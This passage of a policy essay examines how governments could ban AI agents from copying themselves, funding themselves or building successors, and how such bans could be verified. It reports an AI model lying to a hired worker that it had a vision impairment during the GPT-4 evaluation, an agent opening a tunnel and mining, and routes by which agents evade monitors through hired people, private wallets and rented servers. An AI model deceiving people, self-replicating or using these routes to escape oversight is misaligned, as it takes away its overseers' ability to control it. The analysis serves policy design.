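Argentina's government has gone in the opposite direction. Current Argentine law does not provide for a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista, but on 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to change that. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, would create the "automated company", which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. It would also need the word "Automated" in its name,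 according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

President Javier Milei promoted the idea in the Financial Times as a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders would be optional (PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* summarises the article). But even the bill's most autonomous type of company, modelled on organisations that run on a blockchain, would need a human legal representative, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). It would also need a human founder with unlimited liability for the company's first obligations, and a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply.

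The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the plan would create the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate by giving officials a named structure to deal with. He has a point, because an inspector can look up every company with "Automated" in its name but not an anonymous wallet. But a company whose liability is limited to its own assets can hold few assets, leaving little to compensate a victim.

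The government reversed its position on 19 August and will require automated companies to name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, has human responsibility in its title and also deals with identifying companies' real owners. The government's version was still before the Senate when iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* described it, so the wording may change again. An automated company could comply with the draft definition if the final law gives the responsible person power over the company's accounts, but not if the law only requires the company to name someone.

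### Where identity checks stop

Banks are best placed to notice an agent with its own money. They have to identify their customers, and an American bank opening an account for a company generally has to identify at least one individual who controls it. Bayern's company without members would fail that check unless somebody posed as the person in control. Cryptocurrency exchanges that trade coins for ordinary money face similar rules in most large economies. Large cloud companies usually ask for a payment card, which can be traced to a bank.

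New payment standards for agents can bypass all of this. The best known, x402, revives an old web status code that means "Payment Required". When an agent requests a page or a service, the seller's server replies with a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the server delivers. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* describes payment and identity as separate layers, so a seller can take the money without asking who is paying. This seems reasonable when an agent buys a weather forecast for a fraction of a cent, but if the agent rents a server that can run a copy of itself, a seller who hasn't asked won't know whom to contact when something goes wrong.

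Lawmakers could therefore make the duty to check depend on what the agent buys. Anyone who sells computing capable of running a language model would have to identify a responsible person, while sellers of forecasts and news articles would not. An exemption for small payments would defeat the purpose, since an agent with light work might need only a dollar or two of computing a day. The rule would also take some privacy away from people who now rent servers anonymously.

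Self-held cryptocurrency is the largest gap. Investigators can trace every payment on the ledger, but it does not show whether a person or a program holds the key. Stablecoins are easier to police than bitcoin because the companies that issue the main ones can freeze the coins at a given address. If an agent pays Conway Cloud in stablecoins, these companies can freeze its coins once somebody gives them the address. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in this way, though an exchange can refuse to change it for dollars.

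Operators could also monitor their own agents' spending. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking an agent's recorded actions against limits its operator declared, such as a list of permitted destinations. Such a list could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the destination. It would have missed the mining and any tunnel opened by a typed command. An agent that can run code could similarly get around a list of approved payees by writing its own payment program. The firewall caught ROME because it was outside the agent's control and did not depend on the agent using a particular tool.

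### The seven tests

The table compares a ban on any payment by an agent for its own computing with the draft definition, which exempts money that a named person has approved and can freeze.

| Test | Any payment for its own computing | Money no named person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grave, irreversible harm | Rarely | Only together with other powers |
| Little lawful value lost | No | Yes |
| Inspectors would agree | Mostly | Mostly, once they know who holds the key |
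| Detection before harm | Good at banks, poor for private wallets | The same |
| Someone to hold responsible | Usually | Often not, if the agent is abandoned |
| Few substitute routes | No | No |
| Small gain for a cheat | Yes | Yes, except for a state that sells registrations |

An agent that only earns money and pays for its own upkeep does little irreversible harm. It becomes dangerous when it can also copy itself, because the copies would keep running after their owner stopped paying.

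The draft definition would put little burden on honest operators. They would have to write down a limit and keep a key, which most businesses would want to do anyway. The hobbyists who run Automaton would lose the feature they care about most, unless they kept control of its wallet.

The main weakness of a ban on self-funding is that an agent can keep running without earning money. An admirer can pay its bills, as Andreessen could have paid Truth Terminal's for years, and an agent that steals computing doesn't need to pay for it. Theft is already illegal, but a donor who pays the hosting company directly and never looks at what the agent does would satisfy most of the draft definition. The duty on sellers of computing to know a responsible person would also cover that donor and make the donor answerable for the agent.

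A rival state would gain no obvious military advantage from agents that pay for their own upkeep, but it might gain some business by letting them register companies and hold accounts there. LoPucki's worry about American states applies to countries too, and Milei's government openly hoped to attract AI companies. Other governments could limit the damage by telling their own banks and cloud companies not to deal with foreign companies that have no responsible person, much as they already treat anonymous shell companies.

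## Human intermediaries and other ways round a ban

Most of the draft rules so far permit whatever a responsible person has approved, so the easiest way round them is to use a human intermediary, someone who carries out, fronts for or formally approves what an agent may not do alone. Tax, banking and criminal law have long dealt with similar evasion, and some of their remedies would work here.

### Signatures and borrowed names

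A company can employ someone to approve everything. American mortgage companies did this before 2010. In many states, a court let a lender take a house only if someone swore they had checked the borrower's file. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed up to 10,000 such documents a month, about one for every minute of his working day, without checking most of their contents. When this "robo-signing" became a scandal, lenders suspended foreclosures in many states, and in 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion.

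The signatures were dangerous for the lenders because the signers were vouching for particular facts. Someone who only clicks "approve" makes no factual claim that could be false. A law could require whoever approves a second agent to declare which machine it will run on and how to stop it. Some people would still sign without looking, but they would be making a false statement.

Accounts opened in borrowed names are harder to deal with. Fraudsters often pay people to open bank accounts and hand over the passwords, and investigators then look for the criminal behind the account. If an abandoned agent is using the account, there may be nobody to find. Suppose a student accepts a small fee to open a hosting account and give the password to an agent whose programmer forgot about it months ago. The student passes the host's identity check because the passport is real.

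### Workers hired by agents

The best-known case of an AI system hiring a person dates from 2023, when ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before its release for the ability to replicate and gather resources. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported the tests, and the public remembered that the model had lied to a worker to get help. ARC Evals' own account, *The TaskRabbit example*, is less dramatic.

The researchers told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves the picture puzzles websites use to keep programs out. They gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, along with a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its clicks and typed back what appeared on the screen.

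A worker soon opened the account, but the login page required another puzzle. The model planned to give this to another instance of itself, which could not have seen the picture either. A researcher replaced that plan with a hint to ask the worker again. The worker then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot, and the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The puzzle had expired by the time the model submitted the last solution, and it never logged in. The bill came to $28.64. Vice reported that the evaluators found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself and acquiring resources.

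The episode is poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone, but it shows that a worker can help an agent without knowing it. Agents now need much less help to hire someone. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software hire people. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent can search for people, post a task, accept an applicant, check evidence that the work is done and release the payment. The same survey warns that an agent can buy access that depends on a person's presence or identity, which no limit on the agent's own software would prevent.

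It is hard to tell how much of this trade is real. RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its page *Hire humans for any task*, but Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found only 81 agents posting jobs when about 164,000 people had signed up. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a gimmick. One early job paid $100 for holding up a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Others were more practical, such as signing documents or collecting parcels that require identification. The company, which has three staff, says on its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator that it now has live deployments, including an AI-managed laundromat.

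Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 tasks publicly listed on the site on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, though it may have been running scripts written by people, and an agent using an ordinary browser would have been counted as a person. The tasks offered 12,049 places, of which workers seem to have filled about 295. One researcher applied for a trivial job, following an Instagram page, and did it, but was never accepted or paid.

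The marketplace was small in February, but two of Mehta and Deshkumar's findings matter for a ban regardless of the marketplace's size. The median task paid $25 per worker, about a third of what it costs to rent one H100 for a day, so an agent that could afford a server could usually hire a person too. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used software, so a worker who wanted to refuse jobs from agents would have had no reliable way to recognise them.

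### Users who want a system to continue

Some people help AI systems without being paid. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it, for example at work. OpenAI restored the model within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

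Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, later collected 61,846 posts and found 976 that asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through open weights. These were only 3.5% of the posts that made any demand. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it classified demands. Asking a company to keep a product is also ordinary. Still, if OpenAI had released GPT-4o's weights, as some users asked, the model could now be running on thousands of computers that OpenAI cannot switch off, without having copied itself.

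Other users preserved a chatbot's personality instead of the model. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands. Their owners mostly used GPT-4o and often believed that their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona. Some published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others wrote "spores", texts that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it later. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of cases led to a project of this kind or a related one, such as a manifesto. It also reports that some users tried to move a persona from GPT-4o to Claude. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, they brought out something similar about half the time.

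This is one person's reading of public posts, with no comparison group, and the word "parasitic" is contentious. A commenter replied that people who believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble are acting out of misguided altruism. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* notes that writers had mostly used the comparison to parasites as a description, and asks what it would predict.

A ban on replication should probably leave these users alone. A spore contains no weights or scaffold, and a chatbot that only answers its user is hardly an agent. But the draft definition of replication includes a second agent that continues the first one's instructions with a different model, so a prosecutor might try to stretch it to cover a persona that a user had moved to Claude. To stop the practice, a government would have to ban people from publishing prompts, restricting speech to prevent a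 danger that nobody has shown to be serious.

### When one power replaces another

An agent that loses one of the powers that Kinniment and colleagues grouped together can often use another instead. If it has money, it can pay for copies of itself, which can then earn more money. A person it has persuaded can supply both money and copies. Nobody needs to copy the original agent if engineers build a better successor.

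| Ban | Substitute route | What the ban still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A paid worker installs a second agent, or the owner approves every request | Copies that nobody helped to make |
| Self-modification | An engineer installs the changes that the agent suggests | Changes to its limits that no person handled |
| Successor-building | Engineers authorise steps they do not understand, or the operator buys a better model elsewhere | A large training run that no person agreed to start |
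| Self-funding | An admirer pays the bills, or volunteers run the agent on their own computers | Money that nobody can freeze |
| All four | People willingly do whatever the agent suggests | Agents that keep going with no person involved |

Banning all four covers what an agent could do alone, but in every row a person can still do the job for it. This limits what severe penalties can achieve. If it costs $5 to let an agent copy itself and $30 to have a worker do it, a ban on self-copying raises the price of a copy by at most $25, whatever the fine, because anyone determined to get one will pay the worker. Lawmakers can raise the price further only if the law also covers the worker.

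### What companies can do

A company has more ways round a ban than an agent does because it can change who does the work, where, and under what name. If the law requires review of any training run above a certain size, a company can stop just below the limit and have a second firm continue the training. Each firm's records would show a run too small to require review.

A company can also get round a ban by moving the work abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. American rules effectively barred the procedure, so his team transferred the embryo to the mother's womb in Mexico. An AI company would find this easier, since it can send a model abroad over the internet.

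A developer that publishes its model's weights does not operate the copies that other people run. A ban that applies to operators would not cover the developer, even if thousands of those people let their agents replicate.

The easiest way round a ban is to rename the banned activity, calling an extra copy a "continuity service" or retraining "maintenance". Sometimes the new name is accurate, because companies do need spare servers and software updates, so an inspector who challenged every such label would waste a lot of time.

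### Five remedies from other law

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a larger sum to avoid the report. To pay a debt to a Reno casino, Waldemar Ratzlaf took $100,000 in cash from bank to bank and bought cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove this the same year.

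A similar rule would work for a company that spreads one training run over several firms. If the company had divided the run to avoid review, regulators would add the pieces together, and ignorance of the rule would be no defence. Regulators would still need to know about all the pieces. A cloud company that rented chips to every firm might notice the pattern, but if each firm used a different supplier, probably none of the suppliers would. The rule would also not cover independent firms that build on one another's models in the ordinary course of business, because they have not split anything to avoid review.

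Ownership disclosure laws are meant to stop a company's real owners from hiding behind other people's names. Britain and the EU require most companies to name the people who ultimately own or control them, usually anyone with more than a quarter of the shares. The reliability of these registers depends on how well the names are checked. Britain accepted names for years without verifying them and began compulsory identity checks only in November 2025. The US Treasury exempted American companies from its register in March 2025.

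A disclosure rule would require naming whoever really controls the hosting account, but in the student's case that might be nobody. The law would therefore need to treat the named account holder as the agent's operator when no other person controls the agent. Students who knew this might want much more than a small fee. But a student could not pay for serious damage and might not know how to stop the agent, so the host should have to confirm that the account holder can stop it.

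Criminal law can punish someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains the principle with an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

Krook then imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to work for it. There may be nobody to convict, because the user did not intend a crime, the workers did not know they were part of one, and software cannot have a guilty mind.

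A ban on replication could avoid this gap by counting anything a hired person does at an agent's request as the agent's own act. If an agent paid a worker $25 to install some files on a spare laptop, and the files started a second agent, the operator would be in breach, just as if the agent had copied itself. A regulator could impose a fine without proving that the operator intended the copy. Krook would also make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That seems harsh on workers while a marketplace tells them that nearly every customer is human. It would be fairer to make the marketplace label agents correctly first and screen their tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on their sample, which flagged 52 suspicious tasks with only one false alarm.

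Tax authorities also have general rules against avoidance schemes that obey the letter of the law. In 1935 the US Supreme Court disregarded a company that Evelyn Gregory had set up for six days to reduce the tax on some shares. Britain's general rule, in force since 2013, applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

Such a rule could deal with an AI company that sets up a foreign subsidiary without real staff, lets agents there build a model without anyone's authority, and then brings the model home. The regulator would treat the subsidiary's work as the parent's and could collect a fine from the parent's assets. The rule would not reach a foreign competitor with a real laboratory. It would also give up some of the certainty of a ban, because a court would have to judge each scheme on its merits. It therefore suits fines better than prison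 sentences, because people should be able to know in advance what is a crime.

The best answer to renaming is to define the offence by its result. British shops used to sell new drugs as "plant food" or "bath salts", and whenever Parliament banned one substance, chemists slightly changed the molecule. In 2016 a new law covered any substance that affects the mind, whatever its formula or label. That definition was so broad that Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. Shops largely stopped selling the new drugs openly, though street dealers took over part of the trade.

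The draft definition of replication already works this way. A company is in breach if its agent uses a machine that nobody assigned to it to start a second agent that can run without the first, even if the company calls the second agent a "continuity service". But a definition based on results can be too broad. If lawmakers tried to catch intermediaries by dropping the condition that the agent caused the copy, they would also catch every engineer who installs a second agent by hand, and would then need a long list of exemptions.

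None of the five remedies does much about published weights. A developer that releases a model openly is not hiding anything, and the people who run the model are not the developer's employees or nominees. To close this route, a government would have to regulate publication itself, which would affect many more people than a ban on self-copying agents.

### When an imperfect ban is still worth having

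Supporters of bans can reply that every law has loopholes, and that a ban helps if it makes evasion more expensive and leaves a person to hold responsible. The earlier model of replication shows when this is true. With a 13% chance of success per attempt and ten attempts per copy, each copy leaves 1.3 successors on average, so the population grows. Suppose a ban and better security mean that every attempt needs a hired worker.

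Refusals alone would hardly matter. The median task in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample attracted 29 applications. If only one applicant in ten were willing to install an unknown agent, the chance of finding at least one among 29 would be

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95%,

and each copy would still leave about 1.24 successors.

Reports would matter much more. Suppose the agent approaches applicants one at a time, and 10% accept, 5% report the request to the authorities and the rest ignore it. In about a third of the attempts, someone reports the agent before anyone accepts. If each report stops only that attempt, the average number of successors falls to 0.86 and the copies die out. The ban therefore works because it forces agents to ask people, provided that those people can recognise a forbidden request and know where to report it. Few people would meet both conditions on a marketplace that labels agents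 as human.

The argument about responsibility is strongest for companies with money, customers and a reputation to protect. It is much weaker when the person responsible is the student with the hosting account, or an admirer who believes that keeping the agent running is a moral duty and would accept the penalty. Convicting that person also would not shut down copies of the agent that nobody can find.

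A ban can also make matters worse by pushing people towards methods that are harder to detect. Suppose that, without a ban, agents built on closed models would make 100 dangerous copies a year, and developers would catch 80 of them in time. After a ban, half the operators give up and the other half switch to open models, where hosting companies catch only ten of their 50 copies. The ban has halved the number of dangerous copies made but doubled the number that aren't caught in time, from 20 to 40.

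These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many operators would switch. The risk depends partly on how inconvenient it is to comply. An operator who can get an extra copy of a closed model approved within minutes has little reason to move to an open one. If approval takes weeks, even operators with harmless plans may switch, and their agents will then run where no developer can see them.

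## Who could verify and enforce a ban

Hosting companies and victims may notice a forbidden copy of an agent, but only governments can make a ban binding and punish whoever breaks it. As of early December 2026, weeks before the Global Call's deadline, no government is known to have accepted an international ban on any of these powers.

### What governments had accepted

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal that 22 political leaders signed in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". These thresholds are closer to the companies'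 own than to a red line, because crossing one would lead only to a meeting of states. The appeal calls for AI to stay under human control but does not forbid any particular act.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But Hindustan Times reported that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

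Seven weeks later, on 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed France's own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating risks, including loss of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers also promised to set up ways to interrupt their models. These would be useful, but they would work only on machines the developer controls, so they would not stop a copy that an agent had installed elsewhere.

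The French Center for AI Safety, one of the Global Call's organisers, said the Paris text lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text contains no shared risk limits and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

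The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced a channel for serious AI incidents and a separate dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "superintelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected a meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November to advance the dialogue, and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could be used to report an escaped agent, but the two governments have not agreed on any rule that the escape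 would break.

Their leaders also talk about regulation very differently. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme", as El Cronista reported. Xi called in July for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him, but this memo collects encouraging statements to show that China wants to coordinate, so it is not a balanced sample.

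Campaigners have narrowed the focus of their demands from red lines in general to recursive self-improvement, as in the September statement from AI Safety Connect and two of the Global Call's organisers. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit such self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe. The Future of Life Institute's policy director endorsed this in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026).

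The laureates and experts who issued the Rome Declaration in July called for a treaty on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, but only for unspecified measures against AI self-improvement that nobody can monitor or halt (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

Inspection would be easier if a ban started with successor-building, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and they need very large sites to do it. But successor-building is also the power that a rival would gain most by keeping.

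### What existing law requires

The table shows how the main laws and standards treat these powers. None of them forbids an agent from copying itself, modifying itself, building its successor or funding itself.

| Law or standard | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding, the code voluntary | Thresholds that each developer sets, and incident reports |
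| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since 2023 | Approval before public release |
| Frameworks from TC260, a Chinese standards body | Voluntary | None, though they name some of the risks |

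The EU comes closest to a restriction. The preamble to its AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as possible dangers. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, includes self-replication, self-improvement and automating AI research among the model capabilities a developer should consider. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is a conditional ban, but each signatory defines its own acceptable level of risk.

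California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But the definition of such an incident leaves out most of what a ban on replication would cover. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an agent copied its weights to a rented server without harming anyone, its developer would not normally have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

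New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law drops that clause and follows California's approach.

The sponsors of these two laws do not seem to think the laws are enough. In September they joined the sponsors of Illinois' SB 315, another law on frontier AI, in asking companies to negotiate a limit on the pace of development, and to make it one that third parties could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) describes coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The sponsors still want legislation, but expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

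China already has something like a licensing system. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, regulators get access to the model, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The tests focused on political content, discrimination and similar domestic concerns. A regulator could add a replication test to the existing procedure. But the rule covers services offered to the public, so it would not apply to a model that a company used only to build its next one.

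The Chinese standards committee TC260 listed self-replication among long-term risks in a 2024 technical document. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, from September 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as a trend that "demands attention and vigilance", as quoted by MIRI. Chinese officials evidently know about the danger, but neither document requires companies to stop developing these capabilities.

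Governments can also act without a specific law. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, although the company thought the government's concern did not warrant it. A determined government can therefore stop a large domestic developer quickly. But an order that depends on one president's judgement gives other countries little assurance, because that president can withdraw it.

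### Five ways to check

Some AI companies already have embedded evaluators. In September, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, suggested stationing independent inspectors permanently at the large AI companies. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that the proposal follows the example of the American nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at power stations.

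Evaluators embedded in AI companies are the best check on AI agents building their successors, because they could see who authorised each step. They now work at the company's invitation, so a law would need to guarantee their access and let them report to a regulator the findings they cannot publish.

Audits of training records show how a model came about. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. The match is rarely exact, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector must allow a small margin. If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals and the inspector repeats 60, the chance of finding at least one false record is

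1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

This is good evidence of what the company trained and on which data, but not of whether an engineer or an agent chose the data.

A regulator could also require regular figures on how much of the research is done by AI and how much by people. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes confidential quarterly reports to the federal government on automated AI research and the state of human oversight. It would allow four business days to report a material change. Inspectors could compare these reports with the training records.

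Inspectors who monitor large computing sites try to account for how the chips are used. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner's records cover only 90% of those hours, the chips could perform about 10^24 operations in the rest, running at 40% of full speed. That is enough for a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A copy of an agent running on one chip would use only 720 chip-hours, or 0.01% of the total, which is too little for this method to detect.

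Owners will not want foreign inspectors to read their code, so Brakel wants countries to invest in verification through hardware. A chip might, for example, keep a sealed record of how much work it had done, which an inspector could compare with the owner's account without seeing the model. The 22 researchers also want to develop ways to halt individual AI research jobs in a data centre. That would allow enforcement as well as monitoring, but whoever controlled the mechanism could also use it to sabotage a competitor.

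Incident reporting works only if the company knows about the incident and the law covers it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that European regulators should interpret the reporting duty according to its purpose, because a narrow reading could leave incidents like the Hugging Face breach unreported. It cites two other cases from 2026, one involving the software library RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal. The EU AI Act also lets European regulators share what they learn with American ones, which would help when an agent moves between Europe and the United States.

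Whistleblowers can report facts missing from the records, such as a manager signing every proposal without reading it. California's law protects employees who assess or manage serious risks. According to ABC Color, the governments behind the Paris Call plan confidential channels for reporting such risks.

But whistleblowing becomes less reliable as AI does more of the work of building its successors, because fewer people are left to witness a breach. If 50 employees know about a breach and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If automation leaves only five people who know, it falls to 23%.

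| Tool | Replication | Self-modification | Successor-building | Self-funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Inside the company | Inside the company | Good | Little use |
| Audits of training records | No | Changes to weights | Good on the training, not on who decided | No |
| Monitoring of large sites | Only on a huge scale | No | Good for large runs | No |
| Incident reporting | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm | Rarely | Rarely |
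| Whistleblowers | If staff know | If staff know | Good while many people take part | If staff know |

### The agent on a rented server

All five tools would probably miss someone who downloads an open model, runs it on a rented server and lets it copy itself. There is no company for an evaluator to join and no training run to audit. One server does not stand out at a large site. Nobody involved has a duty to report the activity, or a colleague who might report it.

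The legal thresholds miss it too. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the size of the smallest that copied itself in the Fudan tests, and 18 trillion tokens of text, that gives

6 × (14 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^24.

The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. The model used just over a seventh of the computation that would trigger the strictest European duties, and about a 66th of the amount that would trigger California's.

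Lowering the thresholds would bring in many universities and small companies that have nothing to do with replication. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. That approach suits a ban on building successor systems but would do nothing about an agent running on a rented server.

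Customer checks by hosting companies and banks are more promising here, since an agent that hasn't stolen machines has to rent them and pay. Even then, an investigator may struggle to link an agent to its operator. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances of different models. If one of 20 copies commits fraud, a regulator who can only identify "the agent" does not know which machine to switch off.

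A government could use inspectors to enforce a ban on agents building their successors, but it would have to enforce bans on replication and self-funding mainly through the companies that rent out computers or transfer money. Inspectors could only partly enforce a ban on self-modification, because they can check a developer's machines but not a private computer.

### An agency or a lawyers' statement

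In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has worked around deadlocked negotiations before. During the pandemic he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 leading figures in the field signed each statement, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, and the group plans to deal with AI too.

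A similar statement on replication could start from the International Court of Justice's 1949 ruling that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. If a government learned that agents on servers in its country were installing themselves on hospital computers abroad, lawyers could argue that it had a duty to act even without a treaty. The argument would be much weaker for an abandoned agent that copied itself legally from one rented server to another, because this would not violate any state's rights. A statement also provides no inspectors, and a government that disagrees can ignore it.

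A permanent agency could employ inspectors. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues for an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), starting from a proposal China made in July 2025. The IAEA compares the nuclear material a state declares with what its inspectors find. An AI agency could do something similar with chips, though counting chips would not show where copies of the weights had gone.

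The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot punish anyone. It reports a serious breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same arrangement could expose a breach by either country but could not force that country to stop.

### The incentive to cheat

Suppose two countries, A and B, have agreed to ban AI agents from building successors without human authorisation. Each can keep the ban or secretly break it. In this invented example, the first number is A's yearly benefit and the second is B's.

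| | B keeps the ban | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A breaks it | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps the ban, A gets 8 by breaking it and 6 by keeping it. If B breaks the ban, A gets 3 by breaking it too and 1 by keeping it. A therefore gains 2 by breaking the ban whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both follow this reasoning, they get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each by keeping the ban. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

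Inspections can change the result. Let q be the chance of catching a breach and F the penalty. Each country does better by keeping the ban if

q × F > 2.

With a penalty of 5, inspectors would have to catch more than 40% of breaches of a ban on successor-building. For a ban on self-funding, where cheating might gain a country only 0.1, they would need to catch just over 2%. Weak verification may therefore be good enough for self-funding but not for successor-building.

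The danger itself can also deter a country from cheating. Suppose a government believes that its own breach would add a probability d of a disaster costing it L. The condition becomes

q × F + d × L > 2.

If L is 100 and the government estimates d at 1%, inspectors need to catch only a little more than 20% of breaches. If it estimates d at 3%, it would keep the ban without inspectors. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore partly replace verification, but only if both governments believe it. A government that thinks its rival will cause the disaster anyway may see little added risk in joining the race.

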